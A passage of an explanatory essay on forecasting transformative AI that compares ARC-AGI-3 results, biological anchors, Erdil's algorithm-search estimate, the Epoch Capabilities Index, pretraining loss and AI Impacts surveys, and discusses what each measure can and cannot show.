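| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in the September results, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% in the same harness, an eightfold difference. Many readers had instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The harness affected Astra's score more than how long it reasoned. With reasoning effort set to "none," Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

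In July, OpenAI was puzzled that Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did so badly at simple-looking games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the failure to the loss of earlier reasoning. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness that had existing Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against the game, and use it to plan. The models scored 99% on the public games without further training.

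### Two readings of a near-perfect score

One reading is that the ability Chollet described has largely arrived. Astra played hidden games without instructions, and at maximum effort in the adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average it used about 52% fewer, ARC Prize reports. The foundation had tested around 500 members of the public, and its baseline is somewhat demanding because it leaves out people who failed a level. Before these results, at the launch in March, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

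The other reading is that the test did not capture general intelligence. Systems built for the test can do very well on it. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) combined an open-source language model with purpose-built software and scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. He attributed the results to many complementary choices rather than any single component. A model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2 after training from scratch, which would be strange if the test measured general intelligence.

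Familiarity may also raise scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that models' reasoning at the time was still limited by what their training covered, and that this created new forms of contamination. A model can benefit from training on thousands of similar puzzles even if it has never seen the hidden one.

The gap between harnesses is weaker evidence for the second reading than it first appears. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should cope with the standard harness, which is also useful for comparing companies. But the adapter is more relevant for predicting economic effects, because any developer can use the same features.

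Astra's uneven results elsewhere are harder to reconcile with the first reading. The Next Web reported that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's broad index of tests, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse than that model on an economically weighted set of tasks. A system that had just become able to learn any human skill efficiently should have improved more widely. Astra probably has an important part of what Chollet meant by intelligence, but it seems to help less with other work than his theory suggests.

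The comparison with people also depends on counting actions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as an "opinionated decision," since data, time, computation and risk are also resources. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, plus a small bonus for each game completed. Astra used fewer actions than people but cost roughly 27 times as much per game.

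ARC Prize kept to its warning against treating saturation as proof of AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. This fits its stated aim of measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, but it leaves forecasters without an end point, because they cannot tell how many gaps remain after AI closes one.

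### Why Karnofsky distrusted trends in ability

Other forecasters try to avoid measuring intelligence by starting from the causes of AI progress, especially computation, and asking how much of each would be enough for transformative AI.

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky explains why he preferred this approach to charting how impressive AI looks. Computers beat the best human chess players in 1997, years before they could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. AI might match insects, then mice, then monkeys, in which case it would show few signs of being able to do science until shortly before it could. Researchers also disagree about which results are impressive, so they would not agree on what the chart should measure.

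Karnofsky also imagined AI that could do anything a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and thought this progression would be hard to extrapolate too. METR later built its time horizon on a similar idea. The measure has been more useful than he expected, although it works mainly for software.

His alternative was to look for underlying quantities that change steadily. Water at 150°F shows no signs of bubbling, but someone who knows that it was recently at 70°F can predict that it will boil. That prediction depends on knowing that water boils at 212°F. Forecasters can measure how fast computation is growing, but they don't know how much of it transformative AI requires and need a theory to work that out.

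### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report tried to supply the number by using brains and evolution as reference points, or "anchors." Computation is her bridging assumption: once developers can afford enough of it, they can probably train a transformative model. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs. Cotra's central figure was about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP, basic steps of arithmetic) per second.
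2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a comparable AI with the algorithms of 2020. The lowest anchor is a human lifetime of learning: 10^15 FLOP per second for about 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. The highest is all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Several anchors in between assume a neural network of roughly the brain's computing power, which needs more training if it has to wait longer for feedback on each attempt.
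3. Lower the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
4. Find the year in which falling prices and growing budgets make the required computation affordable.

As a simplified example of how the dates are calculated, suppose training transformative AI requires 10^33 FLOP and the largest affordable training run is 10^27 FLOP. The gap is a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. If better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and budgets double every two years, the gap closes by 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year. Developers would reach the requirement in about 15 years. A requirement 1,000 times larger would add about 8 years.

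Large errors in an anchor therefore have a fairly modest effect on the date, as long as growth continues at the same rate. But the lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 powers of ten apart, or about 43 years at these rates. Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it, and the combined estimate had a median of around 2050. Karnofsky considered her report the most informative forecast available. His own probabilities were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

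### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the method in a December 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. His main argument was that brains and computers use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive in the year AI systems use 20 watts. How much computation AGI requires depends on what researchers know, and a new idea can suddenly reduce that amount.

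Yudkowsky also thought that AGI would probably come from methods not yet invented, so the efficiency of 2020 algorithms was a poor starting point. Similar forecasts had failed before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted that machines would match human ability by about 2010.

Karnofsky replied that the anchors were more useful as a rough upper limit than as a precise prediction. If known methods would work at a large enough scale, transformative AI should arrive by the time developers can afford that scale, and better ideas could only make it arrive sooner. On this view, Yudkowsky's point about new ideas is a reason to expect transformative AI earlier than Cotra's median. Yudkowsky did expect it earlier but declined to name a year.

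The disagreement is then about whether known methods would work at any affordable scale. If they would not, the anchors set no upper limit on the compute needed. Cotra reserved some probability for the possibility that none of her anchors was high enough, but brain comparisons can't show how large that probability should be.

By Erdil's account, training runs for leading models passed 10^24 FLOP, roughly the computation in a human lifetime, in about 2023 without producing transformative AI. This confirms Yudkowsky's point that matching that computation is not enough without the right algorithm. It barely affects Cotra's overall forecast, because she gave the lifetime anchor little weight. In 2022 she moved her median earlier, to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

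### Erdil's missing algorithm

Erdil also starts from the brain but treats the algorithm as the main unknown. The brain shows that four ingredients are enough for any mental task a person can do: about 10^15 FLOP per second while working, about 10^24 FLOP for training, as much data as a person gets in a lifetime, and a suitable learning algorithm. In 2025, developers already had the first three for most tasks. They still lacked the algorithm, but evolution's success limits how hard it can be to find. Erdil argues from the size of the genome that the algorithm can be much smaller than 100 megabytes. Finding it should take much less than 10^45 FLOP, the physical limit he puts on the useful computation in evolution.

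He assumed that the required search was equally likely to end at any power of ten between the computation developers had already used and 10^45. Taking 10^30 as the starting point leaves 15 powers of ten. Erdil expected total computation to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of them:

3 / 15 = 20%.

He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He then argued that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 was significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

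The calculation is weak because it assumes that all powers of ten are equally likely. If the algorithm were certain to lie within the nearest five, the same calculation would give 60% instead of 20%. Biology provides the upper limit but no reason to prefer either distribution. Yudkowsky's objection also applies here, because the length of the search depends on how well researchers choose what to try.

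Erdil's prediction about the order in which AI will master tasks depends less on such assumptions. AI should reach human level first where it has more data than people and where evolution has not given people especially efficient algorithms. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, but people have done science for only a few centuries. It also helps if a computer can check the answers, because developers can then use reinforcement learning. By this reasoning, scientific work should be easier for AI than many kinds of physical work. In contrast, Eloundou and her co-authors had found that tasks requiring scientific skills were less exposed to language models.

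### What each approach predicted in advance

Forecasts based on the brain's computing power have missed in both directions or have yet to be settled. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that power at 10^16 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for 2029. That date looks much more plausible now than it did for most of the years since. But Moravec used similar reasoning and was too early, so even if Kurzweil turns out to be right, that will be weak evidence for the method. Simple extrapolation has done worse over such long periods. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come in 20 years and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away.

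Chollet's predictions have a mixed record. In an August 2024 talk, published as *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that large language models could not reach AGI by scaling. The long plateau on the first ARC puzzles supports a narrower claim from his *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." Scores rose once developers also trained models to reason. But those models were still language models, so the results give much less support to the claim that the whole approach had reached its limit.

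ARC Prize reports that one of its own predictions failed more clearly. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected people to remain more efficient than AI even on games that AI could solve. Astra's results disproved this within six months. Leading models had difficulty understanding the games, but once they understood one, they usually played it about as efficiently as a person.

The foundation also claims that its earlier tests "predicted and tracked" major breakthroughs, because scores on the first rose with reasoning models and scores on the second rose with coding agents. The tests usefully detected new abilities when they appeared, but ARC Prize did not predict when they would appear. A forecaster who saw GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% in May 2026 could not have foreseen a score of 62.7% in September. METR's trend was a better guide over the same months, although Cotra's forecast from it was also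 too low.

Erdil's predicted order of tasks has held up best. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while robots still struggle with ordinary housework. The prediction was not especially risky, since models were already improving quickly at mathematics when Erdil made it. But his explanation also applies to tasks that have no trend to extrapolate, and it requires only facts about data, feedback and evolution, not a definition of intelligence.

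ARC-AGI-4 could be a stricter test of such explanations. Before it launches, forecasters could publish how soon they expect AI to reach a given score and which other tasks they expect the same models to improve on. A theory that correctly predicted those other tasks would give forecasters information they can't get from the trend in the benchmark's scores.

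## General ability as a statistical factor

A forecaster may be able to predict a model's score on an untried test without a theory that explains the score. If models that do well on law questions also tend to do well in chemistry and programming, a model's good score in law is evidence that it will do well in the other two. Statisticians summarize such patterns with a latent factor, an unobserved quantity that they infer from correlations among test scores.

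### The g factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a single factor, which he called g, contributed to performance in all of them. Later psychologists found positive correlations even between tests as different as reaction time and general knowledge. IQ scores, which estimate g, predict school results and job performance fairly well, as Lewis (2026) recounts in *General capability*.

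In the simplest version of the model, a person's score on test i, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ.

Here g is the person's general ability, λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on it, and eᵢ covers everything specific to the test, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. Three tests with λs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 therefore have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A psychologist could calculate the first test's λ from these correlations alone, without knowing anything about the brain: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8.

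In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without a single general ability, if the mind had many small, independent abilities and each test drew on a large random sample of them. If every test used 500 out of 1,000 such abilities, any two tests would share about 250, and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5. The difference between Spearman's explanation and Thomson's doesn't matter for predicting one score from another. It does matter for raising all the scores at once, because only Spearman's explanation includes a single ability that would raise them all if it improved.

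### A common factor across AI models

Similarly, AI models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others. Lewis cites an index by Epoch AI in which a statistical model that gives each AI system a single ability score accounts for about 86% of the variation in benchmark scores. That figure overstates the evidence for a single factor, because the statistical model also fits a difficulty for each benchmark, and some of the variation comes from differences in difficulty. There are also smaller factors, such as a split between vision and coding.

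Shared training data and scale could produce much of the correlation between models' scores in different subjects. Developers train their models in similar ways on similar text, and a larger network trained on more text has more law and chemistry to learn from and more capacity to retain both. Suppose that four models, from smallest to largest, score 20, 40, 60 and 80% in law and 25, 45, 65 and 85% in chemistry. The scores are perfectly correlated, but they would be even if learning law did nothing for a model's chemistry and both scores rose with the training budget.

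The cause matters to forecasters because it determines when the pattern will break down. If a company trained a model almost entirely on chemistry, its chemistry score would predict its law score poorly. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its field. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, may already be weakening the correlation between scores in those subjects and scores in others.

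A common factor among AI models also doesn't show that they have the same kind of intelligence as people. Lewis attributes the common factor in each group to similarity among its members, since human brains resemble one another and so do language models. He expects the pattern would be much weaker if AI models took IQ tests or people took AI benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Lewis cites the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single scale so that people can compare models released years apart, even if the older benchmarks have become too easy to separate the newer models. Google DeepMind funded the paper that introduced the method, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, but Epoch controls the index.

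The ECI uses item response theory, the same kind of model that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

- **C** is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals D should score 50%.
- **α** is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability.
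- **σ** is the link function, here the logistic curve, which converts a difference between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Inverting the formula gives C − D = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2 for the first model and ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1 for the second. The first model's ability is therefore about two units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second model's is about one unit below it, so their abilities are about three units apart.

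Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two real benchmarks that are equally difficult but have different slopes: ARC-AGI, at 0.21, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems, at 0.08. If two models scored 88% and 27%, the scores would imply a gap of about 14 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 37 on WeirdML. A small lead on WeirdML is therefore stronger evidence of a difference in ability than the same lead on ARC-AGI, provided that the scores are equally free of noise.

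C, D and α are not known in advance, so Epoch's software estimates them together from the table of scores. It uses models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks to one another. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90% to qualify. The data don't fix the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, has an ECI of 155.1, with a range of 153.0 to 157.2. GPT-5.3 Codex, released two months later, has an ECI of 156.2, with a range of 153.7 to 159.7. Because the ranges overlap so much, these estimates don't establish that the newer model is better.

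Forecasters can also use the index to predict benchmark scores. A model with an ECI of 155 should score σ(0.15 × −5), or about 32%, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.15. But Epoch can estimate a benchmark's difficulty only after other models have taken it, so a forecaster has to guess the difficulty, D, of work that no AI has tried, such as scheduling a hospital's nurses.

### One set of results, three trends

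Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so that "in theory" an increase from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That would make it an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

Lewis argued in August 2026 that no current measure of AI capability is an interval scale. Most can rank models roughly correctly, but they can't show how much better one model is than another. They therefore can't be used to establish whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because that requires comparing the sizes of successive improvements.

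For example, suppose the best models of four successive years take the same benchmark, again with a slope of 1.

| Year | Correct answers | Ability above the benchmark's difficulty | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 73% | 1.0 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 2.0 | 7.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 95% | 2.9 | 19 to 1 |

Progress is slowing in the second column, nearly steady in the third and accelerating in the fourth. All three columns contain the same information, and the benchmark can't show which one is proportional to capability.

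METR's results can be presented in the same way. Lewis found that each additional 6% of METR's tasks that a model completed corresponded to about one doubling of its time horizon. A rise from 50% to 62% therefore looks modest as a score but quadruples the horizon. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers absurd.

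He suggests that the growth is exponential partly because the time someone needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. Steady gains in an AI's ability would then produce exponential gains in its time horizon. If so, the logarithm of the horizon would be a better scale than the horizon itself, but Nguyen and Fithian found that even equal multiples of the horizon don't always represent equal steps in difficulty.

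For the ECI, the spacing comes from the link function. Epoch chose the logistic curve by convention, and other curves fit about as well. In the paper behind the index, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve. With the straight line, the gains in the table would be 23, 15 and 7 percentage points, so progress on that benchmark would be slowing. The choice of curve matters less across the whole index, because benchmarks of different difficulty overlap, and Lewis considers the choice a relatively minor problem.

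A better statistical model would not remove the main difficulty. If every benchmark had the same slope, one unit of ability would always multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount, giving a true interval scale for answering benchmark questions. But a person who answers six questions out of ten on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who answers four. Lewis argues that a precise scale for the test is still not a scale for the ability people care about.

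Epoch's own results raise doubts about its claim that equal steps are equally impressive. The original paper estimated that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 might be twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found it less impressive. It suggested that people noticed less because more models were released in between, or that the estimates for early models were unreliable. Either explanation could be true, but then people's impressions can't confirm that the scale is linear.

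### Benchmarks designed around current models

Lewis worries more about the choice of benchmarks than about the link function. Benchmark designers want to distinguish between the leading models of the day, so they write questions that only some of those models can answer. As a result, the benchmarks used to measure ability change as the models' ability changes.

If newer benchmarks have steeper slopes, scores on them will rise faster than scores on the old ones did, and AI progress may seem to have sped up even if it is steady. Item response theory can distinguish steeper slopes from faster progress, but only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape after adjusting for slope and difficulty. Without that assumption, the data support little more than a ranking.

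New benchmarks might explain an apparent acceleration in 2024, when the ECI began to rise about twice as fast. Developers introduced reasoning models around that time, and many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning came out in the same period. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. He thinks the index may have started to give more weight to the skills that reasoning models were best at.

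METR's time horizon began growing faster at about the same time, but this may corroborate the ECI less than it seems to. METR's set combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and the acceleration began roughly when models had mastered the short ones. Longer tasks can separate models more sharply because every step has to go right. If a model's reliability per step rises from 90 to 95%, its chance of success rises by five percentage points on a one-step task, but from 12 to 36% on a task with 20 independent steps. Both measures could therefore show an acceleration for the same reason, even though different organizations produced them.

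Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and other observations only partly fit it. Epoch AI found signs of acceleration in three of four measures, but not in an index of WeirdML results. Lewis's explanation predicts this, since WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope. But Epoch attributes it to WeirdML allowing a model only five attempts and no external tools, conditions for which developers had not been training their models.

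The timing also differed between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the 2024 acceleration was confined to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If steeper benchmarks had merely stretched the scale, both companies' models should have appeared to accelerate together. However, tests that favor reasoning would favor whichever company developed it first, so Lewis could still be right that the index exaggerates the change. The difference in timing makes it likely that OpenAI's models really did improve faster in 2024, though the ECI can't show by how much.

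### Replies to Lewis

One commenter on the forum page for the essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. That may be true of the researchers, but Epoch still tells readers that changes in the ECI's slope indicate faster or slower progress.

Another commenter replied that temperature isn't simple either, since a chemist might have reason to prefer a scale that isn't linear in degrees. Scientists and engineers manage by choosing a practical outcome, such as the cost of heating a home, and looking for measurements that predict it.

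This is a good answer for many forecasts. In the example with four years of results, extending the steady trend in ability gives a predicted score of about 98% in year five. The year-five result could show that prediction to be wrong, whereas nobody can check the claim that AI is accelerating until someone chooses a scale. A forecaster can compare scales by how well they predict later results and use the best one, without claiming that its units are equal steps in intelligence. Lewis accepts something close to this, noting that football analysts can find statistics that predict winning without capturing what makes a great footballer.

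The reply is less helpful when the outcome lies far outside the data. A forecaster who sets the threshold for transformative AI at an ECI of 200 needs to know both how quickly the index will rise and what a model at 200 could do. Even perfect success in predicting scores between 130 and 160 would not establish what that model could do. Lewis therefore prefers specific questions and economic indicators, since people know why they should care about a doubling of unemployment.

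A third commenter saw no conflict between the ECI's steady rise and the time horizon's exponential growth, because they express the same progress in different units. Epoch's figures support this. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives Epoch's trend for the best models as 16.6 points a year. That would mean 3.3 doublings a year, or one about every 3.6 months, which matches METR's November estimate. The match gives some support to the conversion, but if Lewis is right that the two measures share the same flaws, it is weak evidence that either measures capability correctly.

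### Scores for separate abilities

A single factor doesn't show which abilities a model has. The AGI Score in *A Definition of AGI* uses a theory from the same statistical research on people. Psychologists analyzed more than a century of test results and grouped narrow abilities under broad ones such as memory and reasoning, with general intelligence above them. The score gives ten of these broad abilities equal weight, so a system can earn up to 10 percentage points for each.

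GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 points for reasoning, and none for storing long-term memories. Its total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's, and 10 of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. A company that wanted a model to review contracts might gain little from those 10 points.

Adding up the points also lets strength in one domain compensate for weakness in another, but whether it can in practice depends on the work. A model that forgets everything at the end of the day may be adequate for translating letters, but not for managing a patient's care over several months. If all ten abilities were indispensable, multiplying the scores would make more sense, and GPT-5's product would be zero because it scored zero on at least one ability.

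The paper states that its score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. The score measures abilities common among well-educated people and leaves out physical skills and economically valuable specialized knowledge. It can therefore settle a forecast of AGI as the paper defines it, but a forecaster who uses it to predict job losses must explain how the two are connected. Researchers could check whether AI abilities fall into the same ten domains as human abilities by testing many models on many tasks in each domain and seeing whether scores correlate more strongly within domains than between them.

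Google DeepMind proposed a related framework in 2026. It also lists ten cognitive abilities, including attention, learning and social cognition, and compares a system's results on each with the range of results among human adults. The comparison produces a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses.

Zhou and co-authors (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the demands of each question instead. They wrote 18 scales for rating features of a question, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science it requires. They used a language model to apply the scales to about 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. They then recorded which questions each of 15 AI models answered correctly and trained a program to predict success from the ratings alone.

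As a simplified example, suppose that a model has correctly answered most questions rated up to 3 for reasoning, about half of those rated 4 and few of those rated 5. A tester could rate a new nurse-scheduling problem 3 for reasoning and low for its other demands, and predict that the model would probably solve it. A tester using the ECI couldn't make this prediction until other AI models had tried the problem.

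Zhou and co-authors found that their ratings predicted results better than methods that worked directly from a question's text, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. This is the best case so far for the middle position, because it extends statistical prediction to untried tasks. But it still relies on a modest theory, since someone had to decide which 18 features make questions difficult. The questions also had short written answers. A rating can't yet capture whether an AI will notice in the third week of a project that its original plan was wrong, and calibrating a scale for such work would require results from long projects.

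### Pretraining loss as a rival measure

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that needs no benchmark questions at all. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and afterwards use reinforcement learning and other methods to make it solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, a word or piece of a word, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

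L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e^L, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that intelligence comes from learning to predict and that other training methods are mostly ways of harnessing it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he recommends perplexity as a common measure for developers and publishes OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of its code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

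In their analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss data from 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The Swedish site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted.

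A one-time recovery could explain much of the change. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the recent rate should not last. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

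Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching acceleration. In a research note from December 5, METR suggested that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens to work through a problem. A model can get better at this with almost no change in its loss. The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

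Loss misses a large part of recent progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But Kaplan also found that large-scale reinforcement learning had produced big gains in ECI with hardly any change in loss.

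Ivanov predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released from January 2025 to July 2026, from each model's release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models were improving. Release date and loss together accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI. This fits the idea that shared training methods and scale produce much of the common factor, but it doesn't rule out that training creates a general ability. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

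Comparisons between companies are even harder, because models divide text into tokens differently and a loss measured on one collection of text can't be compared with a loss on another. Loss can also be manipulated. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be arbitrarily capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z.

Unlike the ECI, loss on a fixed text has units that don't depend on a link function or on which other models someone has tested, but it still isn't an interval scale of capability. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which psychologists can measure exactly and is somewhat related to intelligence, though nobody would call a person who reacts twice as fast twice as intelligent. Even perfect knowledge couldn't reduce the loss to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. On OpenAI's sample,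 a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss were 0.6, but only 15% if it were 0.3.

OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. But the phrase doesn't specify which capabilities, and Yudkowsky remarked after the data came out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster can extrapolate the curve to a date, but would need other evidence to tell whether a model with a loss of 0.69 could run a laboratory or only write better code.

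## How much forecast dates depend on the definition

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend to a date still has to specify what happens on that date. Two people who give different dates for AGI may disagree about the future, or they may expect the same future but apply the term to different points in it. Better definitions would bring their dates closer only if they disagree mainly about the term.

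### Every task or every occupation

The best-known evidence that wording matters comes from the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. About 15% of the people they contacted took part, for a reward of $50. The survey described human-level performance in two ways and put each description to a different random part of the sample:

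- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** exists when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help.
- **Full automation of labor** exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, again without help.

In both cases, respondents were asked to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

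This 69-year gap is hard to justify because occupations consist largely of tasks. If machines can do everything a surgeon does, little seems to be left of the surgeon's occupation. Yet every edition of the survey has found a gap, starting with the 2016 edition, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
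|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the HLMI and full automation dates. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have thought that "occupations" included more physical work, or that the question required adoption, despite the instructions.

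If respondents did read the words that way, part of the gap reflects a real difference in meaning. But the order of the questions has nothing to do with the definition, and the format of a question can also change the forecast substantially. Respondents who had all read the same definition of HLMI were asked about it in one of two ways. Some named the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and others gave its chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats describe the same curve, but the 50% point was 17 years away for those who named years and 34 for those who gave probabilities.

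The 50% dates also exaggerate the difference. The dates for a 10% chance, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation, were only ten years apart. The forecast for full automation then rose by 40 percentage points over 79 years, or about half a point a year. At that rate, a change in wording that lowered the forecast by 10 points would delay the 50% date by about 20 years. The HLMI forecast rose by two points a year, so the same change would delay its 50% date by only five years.

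The 69-year gap is therefore better evidence that the answers are unstable than that the events are far apart. A future survey could test this by having some respondents work through the same list of occupations before asking them about HLMI. If their dates moved toward 2116, the list would explain much of the gap.

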